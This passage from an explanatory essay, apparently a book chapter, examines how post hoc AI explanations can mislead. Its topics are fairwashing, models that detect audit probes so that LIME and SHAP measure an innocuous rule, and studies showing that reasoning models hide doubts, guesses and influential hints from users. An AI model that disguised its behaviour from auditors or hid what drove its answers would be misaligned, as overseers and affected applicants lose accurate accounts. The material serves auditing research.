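A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the file that would have changed the decision. A program searches for slightly altered versions of the file that get the other result, then reports what differs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

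For the housing applicant, the most useful one would be "you would have received the benefit if you had given a move-in date". It tells the applicant that one correction is enough, which the even split of Shapley credit does not. But two other statements are equally true of the model:

- The applicant would have received the benefit if the form had also shown €1,720.
- The applicant would have received the benefit if the bank statements had averaged €1,450.

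The first counterfactual would alert any reader that something is wrong, because it means declaring an income above the limit would have helped. The second seems to confirm the agency's original letter. A reader would conclude that the applicant earned too much, but the model also refuses some people whose income is below the limit. The agency could therefore mislead the applicant with a true counterfactual.

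*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a similar choice at an imagined bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have received the loan if they had belonged to that group. It could instead conceal the discrimination by saying that they would have received it with twice the income.

### Picking the most convenient explanation

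An organisation can get a different reason for the same decision even without changing explanation methods. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same cases, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time to fill in absent features. In their example, a model refuses an applicant a loan with high confidence. One run gives the leading factors as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another gives savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

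The researchers found such instability across datasets and types of model. Two explanations could score as similar on a standard measure of numerical distance even when their top features had changed. Some of the variation may come from the way the software samples combinations of features, which the researchers could not fully control. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which going from 100 to 1,000 background records made results more stable, but larger samples take longer to process. With 100 records, explaining 9,000 cases in one configuration already took about 24 hours on a specialised processor.

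*RelShap* (2026), however, treats the effect of the choice of reference data as negligible when the training data and the full data have similar distributions. That may hold for large samples, but Hwang and colleagues drew their small samples from the same data and still got different leading reasons. *RelShap* also notes that deliberately skewed reference data can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

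The way data is recorded also affects these explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines the effect of replacing exact ages with bands. In its example, age appears very important for a 30-year-old, probably because 30 is low for the dataset. Recording the same person as "under 50" changes that importance. Banding is routine in data preparation, so an organisation that used it to hide the role of age could give an innocent reason for it.

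Without falsifying any calculation, an organisation could run several methods, references and samples, then send out the reason that is easiest to defend. Testing the explanations may not settle which is the most faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that common tests, including some that delete parts of the input, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

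### Fairwashing

The earliest demonstrations of deliberate abuse went further and built the misleading explanation to order. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, used that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. It minimises

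(1 − *β*) × error + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × length

where error is the share of the model's decisions that the rules get wrong. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of a given prediction. Raising *β* makes the program care more about looking fair and less about imitating the model.

The researchers trained complex models to predict high incomes from US census data and reoffending from Florida records. For each model, they generated many rule lists, kept those that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that imitated the model best.

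| Data | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Decisions on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditor who could compare the second rule list with the model would see them disagree on a quarter of the decisions, but someone who complains alone can't make that comparison. For individual complaints, the program only had to find a list that gave the right outcome for one person and looked fair among similar people. With the strongest fairness setting, it found a list with no unfairness for each of the 2,634 women it tried in the census data.

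The first results suggested that a rule list might fit people outside the original group slightly less well, which might have helped auditors. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found instead that such explanations can extend to new people and even to other models, and concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a later proof that fairwashing remains possible even when all predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. The survey adds that this limits what such audits can guarantee but does not make them useless.

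### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Fairwashing replaces the explanation, whereas *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) changes the model and leaves the explanation software alone. LIME and SHAP feed the model artificial files, many of which contain combinations of values that rarely occur in real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these files. Their model applied a biased rule to files that looked real and an innocuous rule to the rest, so the explanation software mostly measured the innocuous rule.

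The biased rules were extreme. For the COMPAS data, the rule was to predict high risk for African Americans and low risk for everyone else. The researchers then counted how often the disguise moved the top rank from the sensitive feature to a harmless one:

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates of communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
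| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

These figures are for disguises that used a single harmless feature. With two, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data. SHAP's contributions must add up to the score, which tends to spread credit over several features and leave the sensitive one visible.

The LIME disguise changed none of the biased decisions, but the SHAP disguise changed between 9% and 25% of them. The attacker had to guess which method the auditor would use, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* and obtained nearly identical results. They then multiplied the LIME and SHAP values for each feature, and the combination held up better against disguises built for either method. They did not test it against a disguise built for the combination, which a determined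 attacker would use.

Zhou and Joachims, who searched court records for reasons to defend almost any decision, also tried a way for outsiders to challenge those reasons. For each stated reason, they calculated the share of people it covered who had received the same decision. When a system ranked defendants by race but gave only permitted reasons of up to three features, the average share was 62%. Allowing race as a reason raised it to 92%. For the original COMPAS labels, the share rose only from 67% to 69%. An auditor with a public record of cases and decisions could make this comparison without any explanation from the organisation. The comparison is imperfect because allowing race also produced more reasons that applied to only one case, and narrower reasons tend to cover fewer conflicting decisions.

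### Explanatory inversion

Even with no one trying to deceive, an attribution might run backwards, starting from the output and crediting whatever happens to go with it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this *explanatory inversion*. Their inversion score combines two measures:

inversion = √[ (*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) / 2 ]

*R* is meant to measure how much an attribution depends on the output, and *F* how well the attribution matches the effect of changing each feature. A perfect explanation scores 0, and a completely inverted one scores 1.

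To provoke inversion, the researchers trained models on artificial data and then added a decoy to the test cases. In one experiment, they made a feature that had been random noise during training follow the correct answer. In another, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of a square. A good explanation should ignore the decoy, since the model had no chance to learn from it. But for a small neural network on tabular data, SHAP's inversion score rose from 25.7% to 42.3%, and LIME's from 26.8% to 43.6%.

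Most of that rise is weak evidence about direction. In the SHAP result, the attributions became much less accurate (*F* fell from 64.8% to 41.5%) but hardly more dependent on the output (*R* rose from 8.7% to 12.6%). The text experiment gives stronger support, since *R* for SHAP rose from 7.4% to 46%. The meaning of *R* is unclear, however, because a higher value means less inversion under the paper's definition but is worse in its formula and results. Some dependence is also unavoidable, because an attribution that did not depend on the output could not explain it. A network may react to a bright corner pixel even if it was trained on images without one, in which case highlighting the pixel would be faithful.

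Tan and colleagues propose a correction called Reproduce-by-Poking. It makes small changes to each feature that don't alter the prediction, recomputes the attributions and reduces those that fluctuate. For the neural network with the decoy, this lowered SHAP's score from 42.3% to 32.6%. But averaged over all the experiments, it reduced the increase caused by the decoy by only 1.8 percentage points.

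### Fixing and disclosing the reference

Defenders of attribution can reply that the three housing letters do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The first explains why the model refused this applicant when it would have accepted someone with a complete and consistent file. The second compares the applicant with someone whose figures also conflicted but who gave a date. *The Explanation Game* (2019) develops this reply. It attributes the differences between existing Shapley methods to the different references they compare against, and argues that the person who wants the explanation should consciously choose the reference. Once the reference is fixed, the calculation has a definite answer that others can check.

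This answers the charge that attributions are arbitrary, but only if the organisation discloses the reference. A letter that gives "missing date" as the reason, with no comparison, still suggests that the conflicting figures played no part. Disclosure also does little good if the organisation can pick a new reference for each applicant, so it would have to choose one rule before seeing the cases and apply it to everyone. Even then, disclosure does not protect against a model built to behave differently on artificial files.

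Choosing a suitable rule requires judging what the explanation is for. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposed method for selecting them. The method ranks possible lists of reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They conclude that the credit setting justifies some of the method's choices but not others.

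*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares two rules for choosing references, both of which use real applicants who scored just high enough to pass. One rule compares the refused applicant with all of them, the other with only those whose records are most similar. Neither rule follows from the Shapley formula. The paper also warns that a group of related fields may be too broad for a useful notice, because attributing a refusal to "revolving credit" does not show whether the applicant had used too much of the limit, owed too much or had too low a limit.

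*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) argues that an auditor should explain the scores of matched applicants from two demographic groups against the same reference. If the applicants' incomes are 60 and 62 and the shared reference is 50, income's contributions to the scores are proportional to 10 and 12, and the gap reflects the difference between the applicants. If the auditor measures each applicant against their own group's average, the gap also reflects the difference between the averages.

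Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanations insincere, and disclosing the reference addresses only part of that criticism. The applicant would know what the agency had compared, but the agency would still be describing a model it may not understand.

### Models simple enough to read

An organisation can avoid much of this by using a model that people can read, such as a short table of points or a few if-then rules. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. According to Slack and colleagues, she argues that post hoc explanations are unreliable because they may not be faithful and they present correlations instead of the original computation.

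The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin disputes that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially for records whose entries already have a clear meaning, such as income or number of convictions. The fairwashing experiments indicate, roughly and indirectly, how much a complex model adds. Short rule lists reproduced about nine in ten of the complex model's decisions on the census data but only three in four on the Florida data, even though the program also required them to look fairer. Where the lists disagreed with the complex model, they may have been right, since that model was correct on only 67.6% of new Florida cases.

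Test scores can also overstate how well a complex model works. The newsgroup classifier got 94% of its test messages right partly by recognising words from the message headers, which would be useless on messages from elsewhere. A person reading a short list of rules would have seen "Posting" among them at once. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this becomes harder as the list grows, since nobody can take in a sum with hundreds of terms.

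An explanation computed after the fact can mislead even when the model itself is easy to read. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. They applied the version of the Shapley method that fills in absent features from patients who share the values of the features already included. It gave credit to all seven features that the model ignored, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them none.

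This happens because the value of one feature can indicate the value of another. In an example from the same paper, a model squares the value *y* and ignores *x*. In the data, *x* is 5 only when *y* is also 5, and otherwise both are small, so the average output is about 2.5. Learning that either value is 5 therefore raises the expected output to 25. The method divides this increase of 22.5 equally between the two features and assigns 11.25 to *x*, although changing *x* alone could never change the output. If almost everyone with conflicting figures and a missing date had applied to the housing agency on paper, the same method could give "applied on paper" as a reason for refusal.

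The housing rule is short enough to print. An agency that printed it would give the applicant a complete explanation and reveal a rule it could hardly defend. But if the agency kept the rule secret and continued to send letters about the income limit, the model's simplicity would not help the applicant.

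## Reasons written by language models

A language model that sorts applications can write a reason in the same reply as its decision, although it has no short rule to print. Given the file and an instruction to grant or refuse the application and explain why, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This process produces both the word "refuse" and the words "because the income exceeds the limit".

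While writing the reason, the model can draw on internal values that it computed when it processed the file. The reason may therefore contain information about how the model produced the label, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The model may instead write the kind of sentence that usually follows a refusal.

### Three arrangements

Developers can ask a model for the label and then the reason, which Sun calls "predict-then-explain", or for the reason and then the label ("explain-then-predict"). Many reasoning models instead write a long private chain of thought, then a decision with a separate, tidier explanation for the user.

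The order determines what can influence what. The probability of a whole reply is a product of two factors:

- Label first: *P*(label | file) × *P*(reason | file, label)
- Reason first: *P*(reason | file) × *P*(label | file, reason)

In a label-first reply, the probability of the label does not depend on the written reason, so the reason cannot have affected the decision. In a reason-first reply, the reason can affect the decision but does not always do so. If *P*(label | file, reason) is the same for every reason, the written reason had no effect on the model's decision to refuse the applicant.

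*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only whether the model gave its reason or its label first. One task was to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. On the contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 with the reason first and 52.1 with the label first. The two orders produced the same label in only 58.1% of those cases. A second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did better with the label first. Results for text are also mixed. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of label first, and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

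Liang and colleagues treat a change of label as a sign that the explanation is not tied to the decision. It could equally mean that a reason written before the label influenced it. A stable label does not show that the reason is faithful either. When LLaVA had to match a caption to one of two pictures, it nearly always picked the first. Where the second was correct, it made the same choice 98.7% of the time whether it gave its reason before or after choosing, and was right 0.8% of the time. Position seems to have determined its choice, as it did for many of the shoppers comparing stockings.

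Qwen also replied more often that none of the options fitted when the reason came first, which broke the software that extracted its answers. The researchers counted these replies as a formatting problem, but such a reply may be right when a case file is incomplete.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question from a model with 175 billion parameters. They then cut each chain off at every sentence boundary, from before the first sentence to after the last, and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as it does with the full chain, the reasoning probably did not produce that answer.

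For each task, they plotted how often the shortened text led to the final answer and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows the more of the text is needed to reach the final answer. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Area above the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
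| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of the algebra problems but in less than 10% of the science questions. Its influence did not depend on whether it improved accuracy, since on the logic questions it often changed the answer but hardly made the results more accurate. Further checks suggested that the content of the reasoning mattered where it had an effect. Accuracy did not improve when rows of dots replaced the text, and it barely fell when the text was reworded.

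Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can answer directly has little need for the reasoning steps. They conclude that organisations that need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

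### Later tests on reasoning models

Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models that had this training: four from the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They stopped each model's reasoning after every sentence and made it give an answer.

| Task | Cases in which the answer never changed (range across models) |
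|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool from a list | 87% to 99% |
| Writing a search query | 54% to 88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50% to 68% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 8% to 31% |

The reasoning almost never changed the answer when models chose from a list of tools, the task most like assigning a case to a category. Even on much harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning text came after the last change of answer. Some of that text may still have been useful as a check that confirmed the answer, and nobody can identify the last change until the reasoning is complete.

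How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, law-school admission and science questions. Models trained only to follow instructions changed their answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. Smaller models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning text changed theirs in 65%, and were much less certain of their initial answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. Reworking a question that a model can already answer confidently wastes computation, so limits on computation favour short reasoning and discounting any step that contradicts the initial answer.

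A related test inserts errors into the reasoning and measures the loss of accuracy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that this test can mislead when the reasoning ends with a line that states the answer, such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of such texts lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted only the answer line, the same corruption lowered it by 4 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from corrupting the stated answer, not the steps that led to it. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, models with 7 billion parameters almost always failed to give the correct answer, but a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

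Garcia's result concerns models that read finished reasoning. When the models wrote their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of their answers to his mathematics problems were settled early. This fits the low figures that Datta and colleagues found for mathematics, where models usually need the reasoning steps.

### Confirmation bias

Whether reasoning does any work also varies from question to question within a task. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, relate it to how strongly a model favours one answer at the outset. They borrow the term *confirmation bias* from psychology, where it means a tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. As a stand-in for belief, they use the probabilities *pᵢ* that a model gives to the *n* possible answers before any reasoning. They measure its strength by normalised entropy:

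*H* = −(1 / log *n*) Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

*H* is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 when it assigns every answer the same probability. For a choice between "grant" and "refuse", a 95% probability of "refuse" gives an *H* of about 0.29, and a 51% probability gives almost exactly 1.

The main analysis used Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning tended to be shorter, focused on its preferred answer, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others and more often supported its initial answer. The final answer depended more on how relevant and explicit the reasoning was when the initial belief was weak.

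In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues had one model answer questions using reasoning written by another. They picked questions on which the reasoning was sufficient to support an answer but the answering model had initially preferred a different one. Across two datasets and two pairings of models, the answering model followed the reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases when its initial belief was strong and in 57% to 83% when it was weak.

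Sticking to an initial answer is not always a fault, since the answer may be right. The evidence is also mostly correlational and comes from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions. If the pattern carries over to case files, written reasoning would have most influence in close cases, such as the applicant whose brother has a 51% chance of living in the flat. A model that writes its reason before deciding might then grant or refuse the application depending on which argument it happened to write, so the reason would affect the decision but the facts in the file would not determine it.

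### Private reasoning and the explanation shown to users

When a model reasons privately before answering, the explanation it gives the user can differ from that reasoning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, compared the two in open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one mathematics problem, the model reached 70 in its reasoning but gave 777 as its final answer. In another, the model's result matched none of the options. In its private reasoning, it attributed this to a possible typo or miscalculation, but it confidently told the user that the correct answer was A. Yang and colleagues report that all the models they tested sometimes left such doubts or guesses out of their explanations.

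A benefits letter could similarly hide a gap in the applicant's file. The model might note in its private text that the move-in date is missing and guess one, while the letter mentions only the applicant's income. Leaving out a guess like this does more harm than leaving out arithmetic, because the applicant could have supplied the correct date.

Yang and colleagues took their examples from replies that had changed when they altered the prompt, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use. Among these replies, the two smallest models contradicted their own private answer more than 30% of the time. A mismatch between two texts is not evidence of intent, although the researchers describe this behaviour as "scheming".

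When the prompt set a limit on length, Qwen3-8B disclosed less often that a *cue*, such as a hint in the prompt, had influenced its answer, and the share of its replies made up of private reasoning fell from 78% to 33%. An organisation that limits length to cut costs loses mainly this private reasoning, which an auditor would want to read. Even with all of it, the auditor could not assume that it was faithful, since private reasoning, like any other chain of thought, may have no effect on the answer.

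### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Some reasons are post hoc by design. Developers who want to train a model to reason often have many questions with good answers but no worked steps. They can give a language model a question and its answer and ask for reasoning that leads from one to the other, a method called *reverse chain-of-thought generation*. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use three measures of how far the answer steers such reasoning, which they call anchoring, in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

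*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the reasoning. Words already in the question don't count, and rare words count more.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much the answer narrows down each next token. For a question *Q*, an answer *A* and reasoning *R* of *T* tokens, it is

(1/*T*) Σₜ [ *H*(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far) ]

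Here *H* is entropy without the earlier normalisation. The score is high if giving the model the answer makes its output much more predictable at each step.

*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how far the reasoning makes the answer predictable. With *ℓ* as the average log-probability per token of the answer, it is

[ *ℓ*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − *ℓ*(*A* | *Q*) ] / −*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*)

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the reasoning raises *ℓ* from −4 to −1, the score is 0.75. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion predictable, so a high score alone does not prove rationalisation.

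The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model first writes a skeleton, which lists steps labelled by function, such as planning, inference or evaluation. The skeleton may contain "calculate the ratio" but not the ratio itself. The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. The table uses a common scale on which lower scores mean less anchoring.

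| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Strong warning not to reveal the answer | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The warning made the text look slightly less dependent on the answer but increased trajectory anchoring by 10.9%. The skeleton reduced the three scores by 27.6%, 29.8% and 21.9%. Peng and colleagues compare the warning's effect to the difficulty of not thinking of a white bear, because the model must keep track of the answer to avoid it. They did not observe this tracking inside the model. The skeleton method does not remove the dependence, because the model can see the answer at both stages.

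Training a language model on reasoning written with the answer already known could plausibly teach it to rationalise. Each example presents confident steps to that answer, with little exploration and few wrong turns. When a model that has learned this style later has to work without the answer, it might settle on a guess and write equally confident steps towards it.

Peng and colleagues did find that accuracy fell. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) before training on 100,000 such examples and 33.3 afterwards. It scored 40.0 after training on skeleton-based reasoning and 44.2 after training on an improved version of that method. But the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which lowered the scores of every version, so anchoring may account for only part of the drop. With a smaller training set and a test of open-ended questions, reasoning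 written with the answer in view led to a score of 44.0, only slightly below the 45.2 for ordinary reasoning.

The researchers did not test whether the models' reasons matched the causes of their answers, so none of these results shows that the trained models rationalise more. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning written before the answer was known and the other with reasoning written to fit the known answer, and then compare how faithful their explanations are.

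In their study of pictures and sentences, Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen on reasons that a model had written when given the correct label, using both reason-first and label-first orders. Agreement between the orders on contradictions rose from 58.1% to 93.5%, which they interpret as better alignment between reasons and decisions. But the label-first score also rose, from 52.1 to 88.4, so the trained model may no longer depend on the reason.

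### When a post hoc reason is faithful

A reason can be faithful even if the model reached its answer first. The engineer's account of the benefits model also came after the decision, and it was correct. Suppose a label-first model refuses an applicant whose complete file shows an income of €2,400 a month, and then writes "income above the limit". That reason is faithful if lowering the income below €1,600 reverses the decision and changing other entries does not.

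Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two properties. Reasoning is *causally faithful* if the answer depends on the written text, which requires the text to come before the answer. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer, which text written afterwards can also do. The person affected by the decision mainly needs the second property. A reason written after the answer is certainly false only if it is presented as part of the process that produced the answer, for example as a list of the steps that led to a refusal.

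The two properties can also change in opposite directions as models grow. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually depended less on their written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting words into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the label. Larger models were more faithful on that measure. The results are not strictly comparable because the tasks and models differed, but they are compatible. A capable model may not need written steps to reach its answer and may still describe the cause of that answer correctly.

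Reasoning can also influence a model's answer without being faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues that pointed to a particular answer. In some of the models trained on copied reasoning, the text steadily raised the probability of that answer without mentioning the cue. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, the text mentioned the cue, but the probability had been high from the start and hardly changed.

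Early-answering tests still provide some evidence. Lanham and colleagues argue that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the answer depends on it. Finding that an answer was settled in advance is therefore a reason to check further, but it cannot show which part of the file caused the decision.

The favourable results for large models may also depend on the choice of tasks. Siegel and colleagues used commonsense tasks, on which the most plausible reason is often the real one. A model could therefore score well by writing what a person would find convincing, which is similar to how Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on ambiguous tasks, where several routes to the answer are plausible and a convincing reason is less likely to be the real one.

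## Audits that change the input

A stated reason implies a prediction. If an agency refused an applicant because their income was too high, the same file with a lower income should get a different result. An auditor who can run the system on altered files can check this without knowing how the model works.

In the housing-benefit case, the auditor could lower the average on the bank statements from €1,720 to €1,550. This puts income below the €1,600 limit, but the form still shows €1,450, so the two records still don't match. The claim is still refused, so the reason given in the letter did not affect the decision.

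The exact edit matters because lowering the average to €1,450 would have made the two figures match, and the resulting grant would have seemed to confirm the letter.

A refusal can also remain after an edit because it had two sufficient grounds. A model might refuse anyone over the limit, and also anyone with conflicting figures and no move-in date. Lowering this applicant's income would then change nothing, even though that income alone was enough for a refusal. To rule this out, the auditor can restore the €1,720 and fill in the date. The agency's model then grants the benefit, so an income above the limit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal.

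### Deleting the highlighted words

Some explanations consist of words highlighted in the input, which an auditor can simply delete. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the two checks from the housing case into measures:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* \ *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ

Here *m*(*x*)ⱼ is the probability the model gives its original answer *j* from the full text *x*, *r* is the set of highlighted words, and *x* \ *r* is the text without them. If the highlighted words are the real reasons for the answer, comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting them should lower that probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full text.

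Suppose a model reads a caseworker's notes and gives a refusal a probability of 0.90. Two explanations highlight different passages:

| Highlighted passage | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above the limit | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Conflicting figures and missing date | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The second explanation is much more faithful on both measures. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that the model's confidence in its prediction rose after the parts of the input cited in the explanation were removed.

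Feature attributions score every word, so the auditor has to decide how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, averaged the results and compared them with the effect of deleting random words. On film reviews, the words LIME scored highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. On reports of medical trials, attention weights gave explanations that were plausible but not faithful. They matched the passages that people had highlighted far better than LIME did, but deleting the words with the highest weights left the model's output almost unchanged (comprehensiveness of −0.002).

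El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, applied the measures to a model that reads European Court of Human Rights cases and predicts which rights the applicants alleged a state had violated. They retrained the model with an extra step meant to weaken stereotypes. Over five training runs, neither its accuracy nor the gaps between demographic groups changed reliably, but its SHAP explanations became less faithful in all five. When only the top 5% of words remained, the predicted probability shifted by 0.170 on average, up from 0.128. An auditor who tracked only the explanations might have concluded that the model now treated groups differently.

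The scores look odd, however. The researchers kept only the top words and replaced the rest with a mask symbol. Keeping more of the top words should bring the model closer to its original prediction, but the retrained model's shift grew from 0.160 with 1% of the words to 0.180 with 10%. The original model's shift stayed at about 0.13 throughout. The measure may therefore partly reflect how each model reacts to text that is mostly mask symbols.

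Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four open models whether news articles contained signs of forced labour and which words supported the answer. They also tested film reviews. They then masked the words chosen by the model, by human annotators or by an attribution method, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Overall, the three sets of words were about equally faithful, so a model's own explanation was no better a guide to its behaviour than the words chosen by annotators who had never seen the model.

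In Brandl and Eberle's study, masking the words chosen by the attribution method had only a limited effect. The most relevant words were typically in the instructions, such as the category definition, rather than in the article. An audit that edits only the case file would miss the influence of the instructions.

### Planting a cue

To test a free-text explanation, an auditor can add to the input a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer follows the cue and, if so, whether the explanation mentions the cue's influence. The auditor cannot delete the explanation from the input, because the model wrote it.

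*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) made the method well known. It used cues such as the position of the correct answer or the user's own opinion. It also used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, taken from Bias Benchmark QA, an existing test for social bias. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence to these questions that made one person a slightly more plausible choice (as described in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025). The models' explanations sometimes hid bias by citing this evidence to rationalise a choice that rested on a stereotype. An ambiguous case file allows the same kind of rationalisation, since it usually contains details that support each outcome.

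Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, with rates of faithful reasoning as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although their answers relied on one.

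Young compared models' private reasoning with their visible answers. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, and collected the 10,506 replies in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He then searched both texts for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". Of these replies, 55.4% had such words only in the private reasoning, 32.4% had them in both texts, 0.5% had them only in the visible answer, and 11.8% had them in neither.

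| Hint | Replies that followed it | Related words only in private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer to stay consistent with | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unauthorised or leaked information | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about the grading | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Models openly cited the professor in 58.8% of the relevant replies, perhaps because an expert's opinion sounds like a respectable reason. The share of replies with related words only in the private reasoning varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers contained any of these words.

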